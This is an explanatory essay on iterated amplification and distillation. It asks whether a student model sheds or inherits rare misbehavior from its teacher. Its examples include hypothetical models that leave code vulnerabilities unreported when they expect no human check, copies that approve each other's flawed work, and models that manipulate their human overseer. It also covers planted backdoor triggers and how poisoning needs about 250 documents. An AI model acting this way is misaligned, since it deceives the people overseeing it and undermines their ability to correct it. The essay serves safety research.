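# Distillation in iterated amplification: whether it removes rare misaligned behavior or passes it on

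## How amplification and distillation work, and what counts as rare misbehavior

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, is a proposed way of training AI systems for tasks that no human can demonstrate or judge unaided. In each round, a human works on hard questions with the help of many copies of the current model, and developers then train a new model to imitate the team's answers. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when the first experiments appeared, devised the method as an approach to AI safety. The hope is that models can become far more capable than the human while still doing what the human wants, as long as neither step makes them misaligned. This depends heavily on how the new model behaves when the team it imitates misbehaves only rarely.

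### The loop

In symbols, one round is

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

where H is the human and A(n) is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A(n)) is the whole team, H together with several calls to A(n), and it is slower and more capable than A(n) alone. Distill trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which in this case is the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives this version the name imitative amplification. In other versions the team would supply a reward for the student to maximize.

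*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks one copy of A(n) which design is more useful, another what each would cost, and another what could go wrong. H then reads the subanswers and decides, which takes arithmetic and value judgments, such as how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth. For distillation, developers train A(n+1) to produce H's final answer directly from the original question, in a single call. This training pair contains only the question and the final answer, so a bad subanswer that H noticed and discarded leaves no trace in it, but one that H missed may have distorted the answer that the student learns.

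The first rounds have no model strong enough to compare the total costs of two transit systems. A(0) answers at random, so H ignores it and answers only the questions H can manage alone, such as what one comparable project cost. A(1) learns those answers. H can then estimate construction costs by asking A(1) about comparable projects. Once a later model can make that estimate in one call, H can combine construction, maintenance and disruption into a total. The team need not be efficient at any stage. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, the student can still learn from them.

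Without distillation, the same answer would take a tree of calls. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the bottom level alone holds 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions. Each new top-level question would require answering a whole tree like this, with H spending time at every branching. Distillation replaces part of the tree with a single call, and the next team can build on it with another handful of calls. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H but takes only the compute of one model to run.

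Developers now distill systems that need a lot of computation for much the same reason. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, train a single model on debates among several agents, because running the agents takes a lot of computation and their errors spread from one to another. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a language model of that name, describes a cycle of reinforcement learning and self-distillation. The improved model's responses replace the original starting data, which produces a better starting model. The start-up Deep Cogito uses the method's name. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, it spends extra computation on better solutions and then distills the improved reasoning into the model. None of these descriptions includes a human who directs the copies, which Christiano's scheme relied on to keep the model's goals aligned.

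### The 2018 experiments

The first tests of the method didn't involve a human either. Christiano and colleagues chose five toy problems and wrote a program to split questions in place of H. In one problem, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to predict where item x ends up after k shuffles. For an even k, the program splits this into two questions. The first is where x ends up after k/2 shuffles, and the second is the same question with the first answer in place of x. The other four problems were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding shortest paths in a graph, and finding the label of the tree a node belongs to.

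Four processes ran at the same time. The program answered questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded its decisions. A second network learned to predict those decisions, so the program did not have to run every time. This network worked with copies of the model to produce question-answer pairs, and the model trained on those pairs.

The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labeled examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the aim was to match ordinary training with less information rather than outperform it.

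Distillation and amplification each lost some accuracy. The model always scored below the team it was imitating. The team scored slightly lower on questions of one depth than the model did on questions one level simpler, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These were ordinary mistakes on problems with known solutions, and the researchers neither planted misbehavior nor looked for it. A single network learned continuously from a team that improved along with it, so the researchers did not train a new student each round.

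### Two ways to imitate a teacher

The student in those experiments learned from finished answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) had used a richer signal, the probabilities that a large network assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is much less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and a student can learn from the difference. To test how much a student can learn this way, they removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they trained it on. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because its baseline score for that digit was much too low. After they raised that score, it read 98.6% of the threes correctly, even though it had never seen a 3 in training.

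A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let q stand for the teacher's probabilities, p for the student's, and c for the context, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. Logit distillation, whose name comes from the raw scores or "logits" that a model converts into probabilities, minimizes

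L(logit) = − Σ q(a | c) log p(a | c)

with the sum running over every token a and every position in the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this loss at each position into two terms. One is the entropy of q, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two distributions agree.

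Sequence distillation gives the student nothing but text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who introduced it for machine translation, start from

L(sequence) = − Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

where x is the prompt and y runs over every possible response. No computer can go through them all, so developers have the teacher write one or a few responses per prompt and train the student to predict those.

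The second loss is the average of −log p(y | x) over responses sampled from the teacher. Written out token by token, it equals the first loss at contexts the teacher has written, so with unlimited samples the two methods would pull the student toward the same target. With limited samples, they can differ considerably. Suppose a teacher has one chance in a thousand of opening any answer with a needless refusal. The chance that 500 sampled answers contain no refusal is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and in that case the student has no example to copy. In logit distillation, the target includes the 0.001 probability at all 500 prompts, but Hinton and colleagues observe that probabilities close to zero hardly affect the loss. They therefore divide all logits by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities; a temperature of 2 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 32.

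What distillation passes on also depends on how developers pick the text. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most likely translation instead of sampling at random. This method drops behavior that the teacher shows only occasionally on a given input, but keeps behavior that it shows nearly always on a rare kind of input, as long as the prompts include that input.

Iterated amplification mostly has to use sequence distillation, because when H writes the final answer, there are no next-token probabilities for the student to match. Those probabilities do exist if H gives the subanswers to a last copy of A(n) and lets it write the answer, an option that Christiano and colleagues mention. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher guides it along the way, so the student gets corrections for mistakes that the teacher's own text would never contain.

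### What the student starts from

Two students can give the same outputs and still differ inside, depending on their weights at the start of training. A fresh network starts from random weights and inherits nothing from the teacher's. Teacher and student have a shared base when developers trained both from the same pretrained model. (A student can also start from an unrelated pretrained model, which is neither case.)

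Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why the starting weights matter. They trained a small model on English and Korean and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and an untrained network, to match the teacher's probabilities on text in both languages. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly. But when each was then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never known Korean.

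So old weights can hold an ability that does not show in a model's outputs. Developers who start A(n+1) from the weights of A(n) keep whatever the distillation data fail to overwrite. Starting from a fresh network avoids this, but the student then has to learn everything from the data, at much greater cost. Lee and colleagues also define a middle course, in which the student's starting weights are

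(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the old weights, N for random noise, and β for the scale of the noise. At α = 0 the student keeps the old weights untouched, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. The choice between a fresh network and a shared base also bears on subliminal transfer, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that show no sign of it.

### Four kinds of rare misbehavior

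How rare a behavior is depends on the inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a model's testers as a process that produces inputs, and examines how likely that process is to produce one on which the model behaves catastrophically. This probability can be above zero even if the testers never find an example. It is also an average, so a rate of one in a thousand can arise in different ways.

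Random slips can happen on any input. For example, a copy of the model asked to estimate maintenance costs might make up a figure in one call out of a thousand, and repeating the question would almost certainly get a proper estimate. The failure rate, ε, is the probability that the model misbehaves on a single call. If all failures are random slips, ε is the same small number for every input.

Behavior tied to a trigger occurs almost every time on a few inputs and never on the rest. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse, in one fixed sentence, whenever a prompt contained a trigger such as the word "BadMagic", and to answer normally otherwise. Such planted behavior is called a backdoor. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the average rate is the same as for the slips, but repeating the prompt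 does not help. Checking whether a student refuses when the trigger is present is not enough either. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) points out that the student may respond to a broader or narrower set of inputs than its teacher did.

A model can also have a general disposition that rarely shows. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on insecure code made it misaligned well beyond coding. Such a model might answer nearly all everyday questions properly but occasionally give harmful advice. These lapses would have a common cause, even though they may look random from outside, and that cause may also slightly shift the model's probabilities in text that looks harmless.

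Deliberate misconduct is the hardest of the four to measure. A model of this kind behaves well when it predicts that misbehavior would be corrected. For example, it reviews code honestly when it predicts that a human will check the review, but otherwise leaves a vulnerability unreported. This resembles a trigger, but it depends on the model's own estimate of whether anyone will notice, which developers can't search for in their prompts as they could a word. If the model predicts that developers will inspect the distillation data, its answers there may contain no misbehavior and reveal nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

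For each kind of misbehavior, the student can end up with less than its teacher, the same amount, or more. The outcome depends partly on the retention rate, r, which is the share of the teacher's misbehavior that the student reproduces. If the teacher misbehaves in 1% of its answers and the student reproduces a fifth of that, r is 0.2 and the inherited rate is 0.2%. Any faults the student acquires on its own add to that rate. In iterated amplification the teacher is the team, which can fail more or less often than a single copy, depending on how H combines the answers. Almost all the experiments relevant to r distill a single model rather than a team, and do so only once.

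## How failure rates rise and fall when model calls are combined

The student learns from a team of model copies, which can misbehave much more often or much less often than a single copy. Christiano worked through both cases in 2016. Suppose a team's answer depends on ten decisions, each made by a different copy, and a single bad decision spoils the answer. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the team fails almost 10% of the time. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of bringing this rate back down, and he thought training by imitation required solving it.

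### Why failures add up

If one call fails with probability ε, it goes well with probability 1 − ε. As long as failures are independent, all k calls go well with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ten calls each fail independently 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. For k calls with a small failure rate ε, this chance is close to kε, so ten calls multiply a low failure rate by about ten.

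A student that imitates this team perfectly fails 9.6% of the time in a single call. A team that makes ten calls to that student fails 63% of the time, and one round later nearly every answer is bad. After n rounds, each answer rests on k^n decisions by the original model, so the failure rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^(k^n). A lower starting rate only delays this. If the original model fails once in a billion calls, teams of ten reach a 63% failure rate in nine rounds.

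One failure may not spoil the answer, since the human may notice an absurd construction cost and ask again. But with ten calls per answer, the team has to catch nine failures out of ten just to keep the rate from growing. Christiano also imagined a worse failure than a wrong number, in which a copy occasionally works against the team. Such a copy would try to hide the damage.

### Three copies and a vote

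Engineers who need reliable results from unreliable computers can run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. Christiano's remedy adapts this to decisions. The team independently draws three copies, which discuss the question for a while. Each copy then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The team carries out the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

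If all three copies are good, so is the result. If two or three are bad, the team is out of luck, but this happens with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

or about 3ε². At ε = 1%, that is 0.03%. The case that matters most is a single bad copy among the three, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the two good copies can't tell its proposal from a good one, they might as well choose at random. The bad proposal then wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is back at ε. If they always reject it, only the 3ε² remains.

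Real copies would probably fall in between. Christiano hoped that any reliable advantage over chance would be enough, because the team can repeat the vote, using earlier winners as the new voters. But if each vote removes only a tenth of the failures, undoing a tenfold increase takes 22 layers of voting, which require 3²² calls, about 31 billion, unless developers distill along the way.

### What the vote assumes

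Computers that do arithmetic correctly agree because there is only one right answer, but a question about a transit system may have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of a model that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that pick different good answers don't recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't separate the bad answer from the rest, so it can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

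Agreement is even harder over a series of decisions. Each copy may have its own plan, and once the team has taken the first step of one plan, only the copy that devised it knows how to continue, so the others can't take over if that copy fails. Christiano concluded that the copies would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies also need roughly similar abilities. The chance that at least one of three copies is bad is about 3ε, three times the risk with a single copy. If a bad copy is much smarter than the rest, it could use its vote to tip the choice toward whichever good-looking proposal has a flaw the others can't foresee. Copies of one model should have similar abilities, so this is mainly a problem for teams of different models.

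When these conditions hold, voting can be remarkably effective. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call made one move, and the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a required lead of d votes picks the right answer with probability

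1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

At p = 99.9% and d = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The system finished without a mistake. The required lead d grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but p must be above one half at every step. The puzzle made agreement easy because the prompt gave the strategy, which left one correct move at each step.

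### Trading capability for reliability

Voting costs some capability, because copies that argue about proposals have less time to think up good ones. Ordinary amplification does the reverse and gains capability at the expense of reliability. A training scheme would have to combine the two. Suppose that a step of voting divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, while a step of amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′ units. Christiano's condition for improving both is

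Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The formula means that amplification must gain more capability per unit of reliability lost than voting loses per unit of reliability gained. It uses logarithms because repeated steps multiply the failure rate.

In an example with invented numbers, each voting step halves the failure rate but lowers capability by one unit, while each amplification step raises capability but multiplies the failure rate by ten. Offsetting a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 halvings (log 10 / log 2), so amplification must add more than 3.3 units of capability for some combination of steps to improve both. If it adds five, developers can follow it with four voting steps, which leaves the failure rate at 10/16 of its original value and capability one unit higher. If it adds only three, no combination improves both.

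The condition is easy to meet if voting reduces ε to 3ε², because R is then 1/(3ε), which grows without limit as failures become rarer. Christiano thought R was more likely to be a fixed factor. He called the condition quite plausible but far from certain.

### An illustration with numbers

The following example shows how voting and distillation might balance out; the numbers are not measurements. Let the team vote before each of k calls, and let any failure that survives a vote spoil the answer. Each vote goes wrong with probability 3ε², so the team fails at a rate of about 3kε². The student copies all of these failures, and distillation adds new ones of its own at a rate δ. The next model's failure rate is then

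ε′ ≈ 3kε² + δ

With k = 10 and δ = 0, this is 30ε². Failures become rarer from round to round if ε starts below 1/30, about 3.3%, and more common if it starts above. A failure rate of 1% drops to 0.3% in one round, while a rate of 5% rises to 7.5%.

A positive δ puts a floor under the failure rate. Setting ε′ equal to ε gives the rates at which nothing changes:

ε = (1 ± √(1 − 12kδ)) / (6k)

The lower fixed point is stable, and the upper one is the tipping point. At δ = 0.5%, they are 0.61% and 2.7%. A failure rate that starts at 1% falls to 0.8%, then 0.69%, and settles near 0.61%. A failure rate that starts at 3% rises to 3.2%, then 3.6%, and keeps climbing.

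If δ is above 1/(12k), which is about 0.8% for ten calls, the square root has no real value and no failure rate is stable. Even if the first model is perfect, its successors get steadily worse. At δ = 1%, they fail 1% of the time after one round, 1.7% after four, 2.5% after eight and 3.5% after ten, and the rate rises faster after that. Between the third and seventh rounds it rises by only about 0.2 percentage points a round, so developers would get little warning.

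Both limits fall as the number of calls grows. With 100 calls per answer instead of ten, they are ten times lower, at 0.33% for ε and 0.08% for δ. Adding voters raises the tipping point. With five copies per vote, three have to fail at once, so the tipping point for ten calls without new errors rises from 3.3% to about 10%.

### When every copy fails on the same input

The analysis so far assumes that ε is the same for every input, which is true only of random slips. With a backdoor, nearly all the voting copies fail when the trigger appears. On any input where a single copy fails more than half the time, a majority of copies fails even more often. The table compares four hypothetical models that all fail 1% of the time on average, and it assumes that good copies always vote the same way.

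| Where the failures fall | One copy | Three copies vote | Nine copies vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 1% | 0.03% | 0.000001% |
| 40% of the time on one input in 40 | 1% | 0.88% | 0.67% |
| 80% of the time on one input in 80 | 1% | 1.12% | 1.23% |
| Always on one input in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Language models' ordinary mistakes often resemble the lower rows. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question twice, the two errors had a correlation of about 0.9. Subtracting the average error on each question almost eliminated the correlation. The model's answers to each question were thus independent, as voting requires, but they scattered around the wrong value.

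Extra votes add little in this situation. By a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the average of N votes, each right with probability p and correlated at ρ, has variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As N grows, the variance of the average vote approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero. N votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, so at a correlation of ρ = 0.9, thirty votes are equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes.

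Majority voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking the majority answer raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. But it made a correct answer less likely on 57% and 66% of the questions, because the most common answer to them was wrong. The level of agreement was not a useful guide to when voting would fail, since even on the questions where the answers agreed most, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time for the better model and 28.6% for the other. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives a related result for a mixture of easy and hard questions, where overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added.

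Errors are less alike on easier problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from majority voting on grade-school mathematics, which suggests that the wrong answers often differed from one another. Even in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, though, errors clustered on certain moves. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they kept overlong or badly formatted answers, so they discarded those answers, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

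Mixing different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are also correlated. On the numerical estimates, the correlation between different models was still about 0.6, which makes thirty of them worth 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this overlap is greater among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or an architecture. The voters in iterated amplification are copies of one model, so they share both of these and their weights.

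These studies all deal with factual mistakes, and nobody has shown that misbehavior overlaps to the same degree. Some kinds of misbehavior must overlap more. If a model leaves vulnerabilities in code whenever human review seems unlikely, three copies in the same position will all do so and approve each other's work.

A small overlap is enough to upset the earlier example. Suppose that a share s of the failures occurs on inputs where every copy fails. Voting doesn't touch these, so the formula becomes roughly

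ε′ ≈ ksε + 3kε² + δ

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and each round multiplies the failure rate by ks. With ten calls, the rate grows whenever s exceeds 10%, however low it starts. At s = 20%, a rate of 0.1% doubles to 0.2% in the next round. If the student retains a fraction r of the failures, the factor becomes rks, so a low enough r could offset the failures that voting misses.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

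Christiano's definition of reliability excludes inputs that make all copies fail. His ε is the chance of drawing a bad copy, and a good copy has to behave well on every input. He treated inputs that make all copies fail as a separate problem, security amplification, where progress is measured by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. Each step should multiply that difficulty, until nobody is likely to come across a bad input even if some still exist.

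His proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any single copy of the model from seeing a whole input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. Meta-execution gives each word of a message to a different copy, which can answer questions about that word. Another copy works out what the message means by questioning these copies, without ever reading the message itself. Instead of just sending the phrase, an attacker has to find a message that leads the copies to put the phrase together themselves, which is hard because they vary their wording at random.

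More generally, if the team can split any question into pieces simpler than the simplest input that can corrupt one copy, every piece is safe, and an attack on the team has to be more complex than an attack on one copy. A team made up of such teams would be even harder to attack. The smallest pieces have to be safe to begin with, and Christiano thought developers could test this. A person who tries a question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year. Christiano considered it feasible for ten people, with some searching for likely attacks, to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would have trusted that many to contain no attack, but not 10³⁰.

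This makes the team less capable. If nobody reads a whole sentence, the team translates badly, and after enough steps it might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

Christiano remarked that security amplification and distillation together remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. A model that imitates a human overseer inherits any blind spots the overseer has. Teams of such models can be harder to exploit, and so can students that imitate the teams. But training can introduce triggers that no human had, and a model may be unable to learn the secure behavior. These faults come back with each new student, like δ in the voting example.

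In 2018 Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, lists several possible fatal flaws, including errors that amplification itself makes worse. In a winning entry on security amplification, a commenter named eric_langlois argued that a team flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, as a computer can. An attacker might then write an input that works as a program, which the team runs step by step without any copy seeing anything suspicious. Hackers already do something similar when they take over software by chaining together harmless pieces of its own code. William Saunders, another participant, pointed out that splitting the input may even help the attacker, because a copy that sees only a fragment is less able to recognize an attack.

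### Errors that no copy recognizes

The pseudonymous critic lucarade granted most of Christiano's assumptions: that the human makes no mistakes, that voting works, and that inputs can't exploit human weaknesses. But lucarade argued that the approach would still fail because of errors that no copy can recognize. Voting removes an error when good copies recognize it, but an error that looks right to all of them enters the distillation data. In the next round, thousands of copies have that error and express it in different ways.

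In lucarade's view, such errors are bound to arise because the student sees what the human did but not the memories behind it. An engineer might reject a bridge design because it resembles one that collapsed years ago. The student sees only the question and the rejection, so it may attribute the decision to some other feature of the design. It would likewise learn to imitate the human's cooperative behavior without learning the idea that produced it. Voting among copies of the student would then keep the copies close to each other while they all drifted away from the human.

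Christiano regarded this loss of information as a general problem of machine learning rather than a flaw in his method. It is also unclear how fast the drift would be, because Lucarade describes it both as rapid multiplication and as a random walk in very small steps. After 100 equal steps in random directions, a walk is typically only ten steps from where it started, whereas an error that doubles each round grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds. Errors multiply only if they cause a larger number of errors in the next model, as when ks is greater than 1. The human also takes part in every round and could correct the drift, at least on questions the human can judge.

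Stuart Armstrong doubted that the human could do so for long. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he pointed out that H depends on the copies to summarize information and predict the results of each choice. A bias that all the copies share is enough to control H's decisions, even if they don't conspire. H can make this worse by asking many copies for a plan and accepting the first one that appeals, because distillation will then favor whatever wins H's approval fastest. Armstrong expected the models to be extremely good at manipulating H after a few more rounds.

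Armstrong mainly objects to the idea that a round can "preserve" alignment. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages, but that doesn't show how it would behave if it could also send them. Let T(n) be the tasks that A(n) performs and P(n) the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepts that A(n+1) could be made as well behaved as A(n) on T(n) with P(n). But developers want A(n+1) for harder tasks, T(n+1), with more options, P(n+1), and good behavior on the old tasks doesn't guarantee good behavior on the new ones. The failure rate ε applies to a particular set of inputs, and each round changes that set. A model with a measured failure rate of 0.1% on cost estimates could have any failure rate when it starts to negotiate contracts.

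Commenters replied that Christiano wanted the models to be corrigible, not to learn a complete set of human values. A corrigible model tries to help the user and keep the user in control. If it misjudges a new task, it should still ask or accept correction. One of these commenters conceded that corrigibility might be just as hard to learn as values.

In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter argued that one overconfident answer anywhere in a chain of models could cause a safety failure, so the risk would grow with the number of rounds. Christiano agreed that the questions change as amplification proceeds and that developers would need a guarantee about questions they can't yet sample. But he thought wrong guesses were acceptable as long as the model treated them as provisional and did nothing irreversible. He wrote that training a model never to break that rule might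 be the diciest part of the scheme.

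## The argument that a student will not learn what it rarely sees

Voting leaves behind the failures that every copy shares, so much depends on how many of them the student picks up. There is a simple argument that rare misbehavior should disappear at this point:

1. Only the distillation data shape the student.
2. Misbehavior that is missing from the data exerts no pull on the student's weights.
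3. A fresh network has no machinery for misbehavior before training begins.

If all of this is true and the data contain no misbehavior, the student won't misbehave, even if its teacher sometimes does.

The premise about pull has some mathematics behind it. Hinton and colleagues worked out how a training example changes the student's logits. At a temperature of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token a is

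p(a | c) − q(a | c)

which is the student's probability for the token minus the teacher's. Training moves the logit against the slope, so it goes up if the student's probability is too low and down if it is too high. In sequence distillation, the token that the teacher wrote counts as having probability 1 and every other token 0. If a token never appears in some context, training on that context can only lower its logit. So where the data cover a situation, training works against the missing misbehavior. In situations the data don't cover, there is no direct push either way, and the student's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

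A fresh network initially gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that it writes one particular 20-token line of malicious code is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A student with a shared base can already write convincingly about fraud and sabotage, because its pretrained model was trained on text about both. But a fresh network hasn't learned good behavior either, so all of its behavior has to come from training, which could also produce bad behavior.

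The architecture, starting weights and training procedure also shape the student, so the premise that only the data do is false if taken literally. These other influences matter most when many different networks would fit the data equally well.

### How often a rare behavior turns up

Let f be the fraction of the teacher's samples that contain misbehavior. The chance that N independent samples contain none is

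(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

For misbehavior that occurs in one sample in a million, this gives:

| Samples | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The smallest of these datasets is the same size as the one Mansurov and colleagues used. In general, a dataset needs about 3/f samples to have a 95% chance of including a behavior that occurs at rate f. The same arithmetic limits what developers can learn by reading samples. If they read 100,000 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, but not that it is below one in a million.

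In iterated amplification, f is the failure rate of the whole team rather than of one copy. If each copy fails once in a million calls and a failure in any of ten calls can spoil the answer, f is about one in 100,000. A dataset of 100,000 answers then has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad one. Amplification without voting therefore makes rare misbehavior easier for the student to learn and somewhat easier for developers to find.

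The student may not learn a behavior from a single case in its data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

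The number of bad examples mattered far more than their share. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. So developers can't dilute misbehavior by collecting more samples from the same teacher, because the number of bad samples grows in proportion to the total. At a rate of one in a million, 250 million samples would contain about 250 bad ones.

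By this standard, the ten cases in ten million samples would probably be too few. But the threshold may be quite different for other behavior. It may be higher for natural misbehavior, because the planted documents all paired the same trigger with the same effect, whereas ten natural cases might have nothing in common. A student may also need fewer examples of something it can nearly do already. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which 100 examples were enough to give chosen words a negative slant, and they leave open whether more complex behavior requires more data.

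### What it costs to ignore it

Suppose the teacher misbehaves with probability ε and the student with probability x. Because of this mismatch, the student's average loss is higher than the lowest possible value by

ε ln(ε/x) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − x))

This is zero only if x equals ε. If the teacher misbehaves once in a million answers and the student once in a billion, the extra loss is 0.0000059 per answer. The extra loss would be the same if the student gave a word a probability of 50.17% where the teacher gives it 50%. A student that has to imitate answers hundreds of words long will make larger errors than this in many places, so matching the teacher's rate of misbehavior would barely reduce its loss.

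Failing to learn more common misbehavior adds much more to the student's loss. If the teacher misbehaves in 1% of answers and the student again does so a thousand times less often, the extra loss is 0.059, which is 10,000 times as high as in the previous example. Giving that word a probability of 67% instead of 50% would add about the same loss.

With enough training, even a small penalty would bring the student to the teacher's rate. This follows from the slope formula. Among ten million samples with ten cases of misbehavior, each of the ten pushes the misbehavior's logit up with a strength of almost 1, and each of the others pushes it down with a strength of x. The pushes balance when x is one in a million. Whether a real student gets there depends on its size, how long it trains, and whether it can tell the ten cases apart from noise. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect a low retention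 rate for very rare behavior but doesn't guarantee one.

### Random slips

The argument fails for slips that are frequent enough to appear in the data. If a teacher makes up a figure in 1% of its answers, 100,000 samples contain about 1,000 made-up figures. The loss is lowest when the student makes them up at the same rate, so r is close to 1.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for an idealized student that has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. This student exactly reproduces the average behavior of its sources. If it answers by sampling from its own probabilities, it can't do better on average than its best source.

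A student can make fewer errors than its teacher if it favors its most likely outputs. Lowering the temperature, which Hinton and colleagues raised to bring out small probabilities, suppresses those probabilities. A temperature of T raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T. For a single choice between a good answer and a slip, a temperature of 0.5 turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 9,801, so a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.01%. At a temperature of zero, the student always picks the most likely output and so never makes the slip. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student of a single teacher who errs at random will outperform that teacher if the temperature is low enough.

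They also tested the idea on chess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when the sampling temperature was near zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. Each of the 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and had mistaken beliefs about the rest, but their mistakes differed. A model trained on their writing got over 80% of the facts right when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

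Low temperature has the same weakness as voting. If the teacher misbehaves 60% of the time on some input, a student that always picks the most likely output will misbehave on that input every time. Low temperature also doesn't help in Christiano's example, where 99 good answers and one bad one are all equally likely. And it makes copies of the student more alike, so that at a temperature of zero, three copies give the same answer to the same prompt and a vote among them is pointless.

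### Behavior behind a trigger

The argument is strongest when the misbehavior depends on a trigger. If no distillation prompt contains the trigger, f is zero, and collecting more samples on those prompts won't change that. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier backdoors did not carry over to students. They attribute this to attackers choosing rare triggers to avoid discovery. These triggers appeared in about 1% or less of the instructions in a popular dataset, so the students got no signal about the backdoor.

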